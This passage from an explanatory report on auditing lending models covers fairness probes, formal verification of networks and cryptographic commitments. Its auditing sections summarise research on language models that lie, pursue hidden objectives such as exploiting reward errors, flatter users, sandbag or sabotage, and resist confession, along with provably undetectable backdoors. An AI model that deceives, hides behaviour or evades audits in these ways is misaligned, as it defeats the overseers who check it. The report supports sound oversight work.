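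| Task | Measure | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the demographic parity gap | Average error | Falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Detecting false answers | AUROC | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Rises until about 100 queries per model |
| Detecting lies by language models | AUROC | Rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

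For the demographic parity gap, a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, about as much as more queries did. With 100 queries and a large probe, decisions alone gave quite accurate estimates. A lender that refuses access to the model's internals therefore does little harm to this kind of audit if it answers enough queries honestly.

In the second task, decisions alone don't help because an "approve" looks the same whichever application produced it. The score added 0.08 to the AUROC, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and retains details of the application that later layers lose.

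An auditor who has the weights doesn't need a probe for this task, because they can run the application through the model and compare the result with the reported answer. The comparison is conclusive only if the lender has handed over the weights of the model it really uses. Goyal and colleagues tested access to activations and left access to weights for future work.

The classifiers in these two tasks had only 865 parameters each and were trained on artificial data. The probes that estimate gaps were trained on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps the researchers already knew, and no regulator has such a collection for real credit models. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs, so a single audit would usually do worse.

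### Lie detectors on new kinds of lies

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model classified simple factual statements as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and misclassified a statement that it otherwise classified correctly.

Probes with access to one hidden layer detected lies better after training on 100 replies (AUROC 0.92) than probes without it did after training on 3,000 (0.90). With both the layer and 3,000 replies, the AUROC reached 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though one of the four models, Mistral, kept gaining from deeper layers. The benefit of access also varied because some models' lies were easier to detect from the text alone, with AUROCs ranging from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma.

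With full access and the most training data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. These included false denials of knowledge, false claims by a model about itself, and answers a model gave only under pressure. On the last kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance (0.49 and 0.47). More training data often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a lie arises in some other way.

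A lender that uses a language model to write reasons for denials can't count on a probe of the model's internal activations to confirm that the reasons are honest. Even a good probe would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose it catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, and one answer in 100 is a lie. Among 10,000 answers, it would flag 95 lies and 495 honest answers, so only about 16% of the flags would be correct. The probe's AUROC wouldn't reveal this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common lies are.

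### Race signals behind equal approval rates

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, examined the internals of Gemma-3-12B, a language model that treated mortgage applicants equally. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was more common among Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with White-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10.

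Inside the model, the average difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer, then almost disappeared in the last one. To see whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations of other applications, a method called steering:

$$\tilde h = h+\alpha\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference at a given layer and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. They took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and steered them towards the Black-associated average. In some middle layers, the strongest setting turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering applications with Black-associated names the other way changed far fewer decisions. The asymmetry was reversed in a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, and steering did not reliably change decisions in a third, Llama-3.1-8B.

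These results show that a signal related to race can affect the model's decisions, but not that it normally does. In the layers the researchers measured, $\mu$ was about 1% of the size of the activations, so the strongest setting, $\alpha=40$, changed them by about 40%, which is more than any change of name does. As a control, the researchers used differences between names associated with the same race, which had much less effect. But those differences were also much smaller, so the same multiples changed the activations less. A random vector of the same size as $\mu$ would have been a stricter control.

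For the applications tested, the equal approval rates are the more direct evidence of equal treatment. The internal signal is a reason to doubt that the rates will stay equal under other conditions, and Tripathy and Buckmann found that changing the instructions or training the model a little more could produce racial gaps. A lender that uses such a model should therefore repeat the paired test whenever it changes the instructions or trains the model further.

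The researchers also searched for the race signal with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, and found no feature related to race. An auditor who relied on that tool would have concluded that the model didn't represent race.

### Editing the internals to reduce bias

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on hiring decisions, using CVs that differed only in signals of race or sex and instructions not to discriminate. In simple tests the models showed almost no bias. When the prompts included realistic details such as the company's name and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

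The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. For one model, the researchers examined 63 CVs on which the decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and the reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor could find the difference by comparing pairs of decisions, but not by reading the explanations.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. At each layer, they found a direction $u$ that separates the average activations of two groups, such as Black and White candidates, and moved every candidate to the midpoint $b$ along it:

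$$v' = v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

If one group averages 3 along this direction and the other averages −1, the edit moves every candidate to 1 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the directions using explicit signals. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

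Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with smaller models. They searched for the part of the activations that represents race and replaced each applicant's values there with the average across races. This cut the bias of one model, Gemma 2B, by 37–57%. But rewording the university admissions task or stating the applicant's race outright could make the correction fail. The two studies used different models and methods, so it is unclear why only one of the corrections carried over to new settings. A lender that edits a model this way would have to test the edited model's decisions as thoroughly as any other model's.

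### Auditing games

Researchers test auditing methods with auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it. In a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the flaw was a hidden objective to exploit errors in the system that scored the model's answers. Three of the four teams found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, but the team limited to queries did not.

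The auditing game doesn't show how much access to the weights contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later version in which AI agents played the auditor. A single agent found the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents needed both tools for inspecting the model's internals and a search of the training data.

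A larger comparison found less benefit from access to internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by generating varied texts for the model to continue, which required no access to internals.

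On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the average by three to four percentage points. The investigator sometimes failed to interpret useful evidence, and sometimes followed false leads that a tool produced. It was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

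Auditors do better when a model makes no effort to hide its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a person working with an AI agent identified all three models that openly sabotaged their developer and accused neither of two harmless ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models concealed their abilities, auditors with access to internals classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also retrain them.

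A lending auditor has an easier task than these teams in one respect, because the auditor already knows which property to measure, while the teams had to work out what was wrong with a model. The games are more relevant when a regulator suspects a fault in a model but can't say what it is.

### Behaviour that no inspection can find

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the builder of a model can give it hidden behaviours that no efficient inspection can find, in some cases even with access to all the weights. An inspection is efficient if the computation it needs stays manageable as the problem grows. An auditor who finds nothing in a model from an untrusted builder therefore can't certify that it has no hidden behaviours.

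The theorem concerns a builder who hides something on purpose, and the result about inspecting all the weights covers particular training methods. When a lender's model is biased, the bias usually comes from the data or the choice of inputs, and nobody has tried to conceal it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ordinary bias is undetectable.

A dishonest builder couldn't use the theorem to hide a large approval gap. Suppose an untampered model would approve half of all men and half of all women, while the tampered one approves 60% of men and 40% of women. An auditor could tell the two apart by counting approvals in a random sample, which is an efficient inspection. A behaviour that no efficient inspection can find therefore can't noticeably change the approval rates of ordinary applicants. If the untampered model already had a gap, the same count would reveal it in both models. Similarly,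 exhaust measurements would reveal an engine controller that regularly polluted in normal driving.

The theorem does not rule out behaviour that occurs only on rare inputs known to the builder. A regulator concerned about this can require evidence of how the lender trained the model, since inspecting the finished model may not be enough. It may also be possible to remove a hidden behaviour without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) describes a method that removes all such behaviours if the correct answers roughly follow a certain mathematical form. Methods that need less computation correct the model's answer on each input of interest with high probability. Loan repayment may not have the form that the first method requires, so a lender would have to show that it does before relying on that method.

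## Formal proofs about a trained model

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range at once by calculating with the network's weights. Someone first writes a specification, for example that changing only an applicant's protected trait never changes the decision. A program called a verifier then proves that the network meets the specification, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

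A completed proof rules out even behaviour that a builder has hidden on purpose, if that behaviour would break the specification. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues about undetectable behaviours, because the theorem concerns only inspections that finish in a manageable time, and a proof may take much longer.

### Interval bounds

Most work on verification concerns networks built from ReLU units (rectified linear units). A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Suppose a lender's network has just two of them, with outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$:

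$$s = h_1-h_2,\qquad h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-0.5),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.2a-0.9)$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's income on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a$ is a protected trait, either 0 or 1. The lender approves if the score $s$ is at least 0.5. The trait affects the score, but the specification only requires that the decision be the same for $a=0$ and $a=1$ at every income from 0 to 1.

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, replaces each number in the calculation with the range it can take. If $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, then $2x-0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1.5. The input to $h_2$ lies between −0.9 and 0.1 for $a=0$, and between −0.7 and 0.3 for $a=1$, so $h_2$ is at most 0.1 or 0.3. Subtracting gives

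$$-0.1\le s\le 1.5\ \text{ for } a=0,\qquad -0.3\le s\le 1.5\ \text{ for } a=1$$

Both ranges include scores above and below 0.5, so the bounds don't show whether the decisions agree. The bounds are correct, but they are loose because the method bounds each unit separately even though both depend on the same income. For example, a score of −0.3 would need $h_1=0$, which requires an income of at most 0.25, and $h_2=0.3$, which requires an income of 1.

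### Splitting into cases

A ReLU unit is either off, with output zero, or on, with its output equal to its input. Once the verifier has assumed a state for every unit, the score is a linear formula.

| Trait | Income | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0$ | 0 to 0.25 | off | off | $0$ | Deny |
| $a=0$ | 0.25 to 0.9 | on | off | $2x-0.5$ | Approve from $x=0.5$ |
| $a=0$ | 0.9 to 1 | on | on | $x+0.4$ | Approve |
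| $a=1$ | 0 to 0.25 | off | off | $0$ | Deny |
| $a=1$ | 0.25 to 0.7 | on | off | $2x-0.5$ | Approve from $x=0.5$ |
| $a=1$ | 0.7 to 1 | on | on | $x+0.2$ | Approve |

The remaining combination, with $h_1$ off and $h_2$ on, can't occur because no income is both below 0.25 and above 0.7. For either value of $a$, the lender approves exactly when the income is at least 0.5. Checking six cases therefore proves that the trait never changes the decision for any of the infinitely many possible incomes.

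Replacing 0.2 with 0.6 makes the decision depend on $a$ for some applicants. At an income of 0.5, $h_1$ is 0.5. For $a=0$, the input to $h_2$ is −0.4, so the score is 0.5 and the lender approves. For $a=1$, the input is 0.2, so the score is 0.3 and the lender denies. Anyone can confirm this counterexample with two queries. The same case analysis shows that applicants with $a=1$ now need an income of 0.7, so the trait decides the outcome for everyone with an income between 0.5 and 0.7.

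A verifier can also split the range of inputs instead of the units. In the original network, interval bounds are enough if the verifier cuts the incomes at 0.5 and 0.7. Below 0.5, every score is under 0.5. From 0.5 to 0.7, $h_2$ is zero and the score lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Above 0.7, $h_1$ is at least 0.9 and $h_2$ is at most 0.3, so the score is at least 0.6. The cut at 0.5 was lucky, because it fell exactly on the approval threshold. Any piece with the threshold in its interior, however small, contains both approvals and denials, so bounds on the score can't settle that piece.

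### How a solver searches

In practice, a verifier passes the cases to a solver, which searches for a violation. For the lender's network, the solver gets two copies with the same income, one with $a=0$ and one with $a=1$, and searches for an income where the first copy approves and the second denies. Suppose $h_1$ is on in both copies and $h_2$ is on only for $a=1$. The income must then lie between 0.7 and 0.9, but a denial for $a=1$ requires $x+0.2<0.5$. No income satisfies both conditions, so the solver discards the case. The specification holds if the solver discards every case in this search and in a second search with approval and denial swapped.

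The number of possible cases doubles with each unit. Many verifiers therefore give each unit a switch $b$, equal to 1 for on and 0 for off, and let the solver choose the switches. If the unit has input $z$ and output $y$, and $z$ always lies between $-M$ and $M$, the conditions are

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le Mb,\qquad y\le z+M(1-b)$$

The constraints force $y=z$ when $b=1$ and $y=0$ when $b=0$. Interval bounds give a suitable $M$. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial software exists.

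Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoided most of the splitting. Their solver treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't fit the ReLU function. It corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into on and off only if the corrections keep failing. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), many units never need a split. Katz and colleagues tested the solver on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, which allows about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations of states. The solver still proved several properties, for instance that the system always gives the all-clear when the other aircraft is far enough away.

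### Undecidable problems and slow ones

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, if some programs' behaviour has that property and others' lacks it. The problem is undecidable partly because programs can run forever, and no algorithm can always predict whether they will. People sometimes cite this result, known as Rice's theorem, to argue that nobody can prove anything about software in general, and therefore not about a neural network either.

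A fixed ReLU network performs a known number of additions, multiplications and comparisons and then stops. Its $n$ units have at most $2^n$ combinations of on and off, and a standard algorithm can check each combination for a violation of a specification made of linear conditions over a bounded range. Verifying such a specification is therefore decidable, meaning that a verifier with enough time always reaches the right answer.

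The difficulty with formal proofs is the time they can take. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any permitted input leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input is quick, but no known method finds such an input quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, each of $n$ clauses demands that at least one of three statements be true. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can check a clause:

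$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

This gives 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 otherwise. The results for all clauses add up to $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method in decades.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in this proof. They also proved that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so a regulator can't remove the difficulty by requiring shallow networks. Limiting the number of ReLU units does help, because verification then takes only polynomial time.

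NP-completeness concerns the worst case and doesn't predict how long a proof about a particular credit model will take. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. Rice's theorem still applies to the ordinary code around a network, but it only rules out a method that works for all programs, not a proof about a particular one.

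### Results on credit networks

Biswas and Rajan (2022) built Fairify, a tool that checks whether a network meets the specification used above, that no two applicants who differ only in a protected trait get different decisions. Fairify divides the input range into pieces. For each piece, it removes the neurons that interval bounds or a small separate proof show are always off, then passes the remaining network to a solver. Biswas and Rajan applied it to 25 networks of 10 to 318 neurons, trained to predict credit risk, income or the response to a bank's marketing. Most of the networks came from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share their work.

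Within 30 minutes per network, Fairify found violations in 19 of the 25 networks and reached no verdict on the other six. With an hour and smaller pieces, it found violations in three of those six. A general-purpose solver without the cutting and pruning reached a verdict on only one of the 25 networks, even with 30 hours for each.

An auditor who receives a formal proof should ask which network it covers. When a piece of the input space takes too long to verify, Fairify also removes units that were off in 1,000 simulated runs and would probably stay off. The proof then covers the pruned network and may not hold for the original, so Biswas and Rajan suggest that the owner deploy the pruned version.

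*FairQuant* (2024) describes a faster tool that also measures how much of the input range it has settled. The tool writes the bounds as formulas in the inputs, which loses less information than using plain numbers, and repeatedly halves the range of whichever input affects the score most. Both tools analysed five networks trained on the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants, with age as the protected trait.

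| Hidden neurons | Test accuracy | Range proved fair by Fairify | Range proved fair by FairQuant | Counterexamples found by FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.7% | 0% | 32.7% | 31,585 |
| 100 | 74.7% | 0% | 42.2% | 32,655 |
| 9 | 75.3% | 3.0% | 58.4% | 25,963 |
| 10 | 70.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 77 |
| 124 | 69.3% | 0% | 99.8% | 9 |

FairQuant took at most 32 seconds on each of these networks. It found counterexamples in all 32 networks across the paper's four datasets.

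The largest credit network has the highest certified share, so size doesn't explain which networks were easy to verify, but accuracy might. In the German Credit data, 700 of the 1,000 applicants were good risks, so a lender who approved everyone would be right 70% of the time. The two networks with nearly complete proofs are right 70.7% and 69.3% of the time. They may simply approve almost everybody, which would make equal treatment easy to achieve and to prove.

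The number of inputs also seems to matter more than the number of neurons. The credit networks have 20 inputs. For networks that predict reoffending from six inputs, FairQuant settled nearly the whole range even with 10,000 hidden neurons, proving about 98% of it fair and about 2% unfair. A lender whose model uses only a few inputs therefore has a better chance of a complete proof.

The certified shares count every combination of inputs equally. The German Credit inputs allow over 435 trillion combinations, and the 0.2% that FairQuant left undecided for the largest network is about 800 billion. Real applicants account for a tiny fraction of these combinations, and they could be concentrated in the certified part or in the rest. An auditor with the lender's records could count how many past applicants fall in each part, which would be more informative than the certified share of all combinations.

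### Group fairness needs a population

A verifier needs only the network to prove that matched pairs are treated equally, but the demographic parity gap also depends on who applies. To prove a bound on the gap, the auditor has to add a population model, which describes mathematically how incomes and other inputs are distributed in each group.

The two-unit network treats every matched pair equally but can still produce different approval rates for the two groups. It approves everyone with an income of at least 0.5, whatever the trait. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the group with $a=0$ and from 0 to 0.8 in the group with $a=1$. The lender then approves 50% of the first group and $0.3/0.8$, or 37.5%, of the second, a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

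Several tools can do such calculations. FairSquare, which Aws Albarghouthi and three colleagues published in 2017, divides the approved applicants, and separately the denied applicants, into boxes, such as incomes from 0.5 to 0.6 combined with a certain range of debts, and adds up the boxes' probabilities. As the boxes cover more of the range, the bounds on each group's approval rate narrow until they show whether the difference is acceptable. Justicia, which Bishwamittra Ghosh, Debabrota Basu and Kuldeep Meel published in 2021, translates the classifier and the population into a logical formula with probabilities and calculates the approval rates from that. It suits decision trees and linear classifiers, which convert easily into yes-or-no logic.

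FairSquare and Justicia give results that are certain for the given population model. VeriFair, which Osbert Bastani, Xin Zhang and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2019, draws artificial applicants from the population model and counts approvals, so its verdict could be wrong by chance. FairSquare is probabilistic only in the sense that the property it checks is about probabilities, although Biswas and Rajan apply the term to both FairSquare and VeriFair.

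That chance can be tiny, because artificial applicants cost almost nothing. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), an estimate of one group's approval rate lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the sample size is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Keeping the error within one percentage point takes about 18,400 artificial applicants if a 5% chance of failure is acceptable, and about 119,000 if the chance must be one in ten billion. A computer can run that many through a credit model in seconds, but few lenders have that many real applicants.

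For a regulator, the risk that the population model is wrong matters far more than the difference between certainty and a one-in-ten-billion chance of error. If incomes in the group with $a=1$ actually go no higher than 0.6, the lender approves only 16.7% of that group, and the gap is 33 percentage points instead of 12.5, even though the arithmetic behind the earlier figure is correct. An auditor can test the population model against recent applications, but that test is subject to the sampling error that the proof seemed to avoid and to any errors in the estimates of race. The population model also needs updating when the lender advertises in a new region.

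### Training and repair with guarantees

Since verifiers find violations in most ordinary networks, some researchers build the guarantee into training. In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2023) added a penalty for treating similar people differently, then calculated provable bounds for the finished network. They report that individual fairness over the whole input range improved by 96%, without a significant loss of accuracy.

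In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) start with a network whose weights are so close to zero that no protected trait changes its decisions. The verification tool Fairify can prove this in minutes. During training, the algorithm randomly replaces some recorded values of the protected trait with others, at a rate chosen so that the trait's influence on the weights cancels out on average. The main experiments used networks with 124 hidden neurons and six datasets, including German Credit.

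In all six, changing the trait changed no decisions on the test data. With ordinary training, changing the recorded sex altered 13% of the German Credit decisions, and changing the age group altered 11.5%.

Zhang and Sun describe their method as a formal guarantee for every input, but their central theorem shows only that a network is "expected" to stay fair after a training update. The proof assumes that updates are small and replaces random quantities with their averages, so the network could still drift from fairness in an actual training run. They consider it unnecessary to verify the network again after training. For the credit data, the remaining evidence is a test on 200 people that found no failures, which by the rule of three is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. Running a verifier on the finished network would be a better basis for a certificate.

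The credit result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the method preserved fairness in networks that had gained no accuracy from training. The untrained starting network was right about 75.55% of applicants. The trained networks were right about 75.5% or 75.0%, depending on the protected trait, and ordinary training reached 75.5%. The census data are better evidence, because accuracy there rose from 75.4% to 83.2%, almost the 83.3% of ordinary training.

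A lender may prefer to correct an existing network. Ma, Xuan and colleagues do this in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They take 100 people from the training data and, for each one, consider the set of everyone who differs only in the protected trait. They first adjust the network to narrow the interval bounds on its internal values for each set. They then use a mixed-integer program to find the smallest change to the last layer that puts all the scores within each set on the same side of the cut-off.

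| Measure, averaged over nine combinations of dataset and trait | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment among the 100 chosen people | 9.22% | 0% |
| Unequal treatment in the full dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% |
| Unequal treatment in 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% |

A repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Only the first row of the table is a proof; the improvement in the other two rows is encouraging, but it is a test result. If the trait is sex, recorded with two values, the proof covers 100 pairs of applications, which an auditor could check with 200 queries. The proof is more useful when people also count as similar despite small differences in another input, such as the size of the loan, because there can then be too many similar people to test one by one.

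On the German Credit data, Ma and colleagues found no unequal treatment after the repair in either the dataset or the random inputs. Accuracy fell from 72.67% to 69.67%, again about the same as approving everyone. Before accepting such a repair, a regulator should ask how many applicants the repaired network rejects.

### Outside the specification

A US lender's model normally doesn't receive race or sex as an input, so the specification holds trivially and the proof provides no evidence about proxies. If the lender replaced $a$ in the two-unit network with an indicator for certain postcodes, the network would still pass verification, even if nearly everyone in those postcodes belonged to one racial group.

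The auditor could add postcode to the list of inputs that must not change the decision. Every model whose decisions depend on postcode would then fail, even if it uses postcode for lawful reasons. Fairify also accepts looser definitions of similarity, in which people count as similar even if they differ in some other respect. Biswas and Rajan tried two sets of these specifications, and Fairify found violations in 21 of the 25 networks with one set and 22 with the other. Someone still has to decide which of those differences the law should ignore.

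The proof about the two-unit network covers approval at a cut-off of 0.5, but not the score itself. At an income of 1, applicants with $a=0$ score 1.4 and those with $a=1$ score 1.2. If the lender also uses the score to set interest rates, the trait affects those rates. The result can also fail at a different cut-off. At 1.25, the lender would approve applicants with $a=0$ from an income of 0.875 and nobody with $a=1$.

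The software around the network can also break the guarantee for the system as a whole. Suppose some applicants leave the income field empty, and the lender's program fills it with the average for the applicant's group, 0.55 for $a=0$ and 0.45 for $a=1$. An applicant with $a=0$ then gets a loan and an otherwise identical applicant with $a=1$ does not. The proof about the network is still correct, but it covers only cases where the income stays the same when the trait changes, and here the lender's program changes the income too. An auditor can include such a program in the specification if it is simple enough, or test the whole system with pairs of applications.

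### Engines and sensors

For a diesel controller, the equivalent of a lending decision is the target for fresh air, and a verifier can prove that this target never leaves a permitted band. The controller built by Kampmeier and colleagues hardly needs a verifier, because its final form is a look-up table. If the control unit interpolates linearly between entries, the result always lies between the neighbouring values, so checking that every entry is within the band proves that the target always is too. A network that reads many sensors and replaces the whole control function would need the methods above.

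However, the law limits emissions, which also depend on air temperature, humidity and valve wear. To prove that emissions stay within a limit, the auditor needs equations for the engine as well as the network. Proving func-cleanness would require the same equations, because it also compares emissions. Combustion is nonlinear, so splitting the network into cases no longer leaves simple linear problems.

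A proof gets larger as it covers a longer period, because the controller's output changes the state of the engine, which determines the controller's next inputs. With ten updates a second, a proof about one minute of driving has to cover 600 copies of the network. If each copy has 100 ReLU units, the proof has to cover 60,000 units.

The sensor readings that the network receives can also differ from the actual conditions in the engine. If the air-flow sensor reads 5% too low, the controller meets its target according to the sensor but lets in about 5% more fresh air than intended. Less exhaust then flows back into the cylinders, and nitrogen oxides rise. An auditor can allow for this by specifying a margin of error for the sensors and the engine model, and requiring the proof to hold for every error within that margin. Measurements on real engines, including old ones, then have to show that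 the margin is wide enough.

### What a narrow proof rules out

Narrow proofs are still useful despite these gaps. A model that passes 3,000 random tests could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, whereas a proof of the same property rules out all failures in the stated range. The proof doesn't require a random sample, a population model or honest answers from the lender, but the auditor must have the weights of the deployed model. A lender that refuses to hand over the weights might offer a zero-knowledge proof instead.

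An unfinished proof can also be useful. If a verifier has settled most of the range, the auditor can concentrate paired tests on the rest.

A narrow proof is most valuable where the law contains a narrow rule. Regulation B lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but they may not count it against applicants who are 62 or older. Much of this rule can be written as a specification that, with everything else unchanged, no age below 62 may give a better score than an age of 62 or above. The proof isn't trivial, because the rule only matters when age is an input to the model. It would also cover the rare older applicants whom a random sample is likely to miss.

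## Linking the audited model to the deployed one

A formal proof about a network, or an inspection of its weights, applies only to the file the lender gave the auditor. Applicants get their decisions from a server the auditor doesn't control, which may run an older version, a retrained model or other software. If the file has an approval gap of 2 points and the model on the server has a gap of 12, the audit is correct about the file but doesn't help applicants. Cryptographic methods can link the audited model to the deployed one, and some also let the lender keep the weights secret from the auditor.

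### Committing to a loan classifier

A cryptographic commitment fixes a model without revealing it. The lender saves the classifier's weights in a file $m$, draws a long random number $\rho$ and publishes

$$\mathrm{com}=\mathrm{Commit}(m;\rho)$$

In a simple version, Commit is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 64 characters. The commitment is *hiding* if the string reveals nothing about the weights, and *binding* if the lender can't find a second model that matches the same string. Hiding depends on the random number, because without it a competitor who guessed the weights of a small scorecard could confirm the guess by hashing them.

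A commitment alone doesn't show which model the server uses. The lender could publish the commitment and then use a different model to answer applicants.

### Proving that a decision came from the committed model

To connect the string to real decisions, the lender can attach a zero-knowledge proof to each one. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the usual sequence for an insurance company. For a lender it would go as follows:

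1. The lender commits to the classifier and publishes the string.
2. The auditor checks the classifier behind the string and, if it passes, signs the string.
3. An applicant submits an application $x$ and receives a decision $y$ with a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the signed string.

In step 3, the lender proves that it knows a model $m$ and a number $\rho$ for which

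$$\mathrm{com}=\mathrm{Commit}(m;\rho)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_m(x)=y$$

The proof system is *sound* if a lender has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. It is *zero-knowledge* if the applicant learns nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

The two-unit network from the account of formal proofs shows how anyone can check a calculation on hidden numbers. The lender commits to every intermediate number as well as to the weights. If a ReLU unit has input $z$ and output $h$, the conditions

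$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h(h-z)=0$$

hold only if $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The whole decision becomes a list of such conditions, together with additions and multiplications. Many proof systems encode the numbers as polynomials in such a way that an error anywhere in the list makes two polynomials differ. The checker picks a random point, and the lender reveals the polynomials' values there in masked form. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree on at most a million points. If there are $2^{61}$ points to choose from, an error escapes notice less than once in a trillion times.

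These systems calculate with whole numbers, so the lender has to round the weights and run the rounded model on its server too. Otherwise an applicant near the cut-off might get a decision for which no valid proof exists. The applicant also has to know all the inputs to check the proof. Lenders usually add a credit record to the application, and an applicant who can't see that record can't check a proof that depends on it.

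### A certificate for each applicant

Even if a decision came from the committed model, it may be unfair. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, therefore add a certificate of individual fairness to each decision. It consists of a distance $\varepsilon$ such that everyone within that distance of the applicant would get the same decision, whatever their sex:

$$d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x')=f(x)$$

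The distance $d$ ignores the protected trait and gives all other inputs equal weight, measured in standard deviations.

The lender's algorithm uses the same on-or-off cases as a verifier. Each case covers one region of possible applicants. The algorithm starts in the applicant's region and works outwards, nearest border first, until it reaches a border where the decision changes. It repeats the search for each value of the protected trait and reports the smallest distance. The proof covers only the regions that the search visited. To save computation, the algorithm also uses a distance that is easier to prove and never larger than the exact one.

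Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers, the largest with eight units in one layer and two in the other. On the German Credit data, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and filled 43.5 kilobytes, and checking one took seconds. The time depends on how many borders the search crosses, and the researchers expect the method to be impractical for very large networks.

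The size of $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret. The two-unit network approves everyone with an income of at least 0.5, whatever the trait, yet an applicant with an income of 0.51 would get a certificate of only 0.01 because that income is close to the cut-off. In the unfair version of that network, the cut-off is 0.5 for one group and 0.7 for the other. At an income of 0.62, the distances to the two cut-offs are 0.12 and 0.08, so the paper's main algorithm would report 0.08. The correct value is zero, because changing the trait alone reverses the decision. The algorithm measures the distance separately for each value of the trait and never compares the decisions. A regulator should require this comparison, which takes only one more proof of a decision for each additional value of the trait.

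### Auditing the decisions that people received

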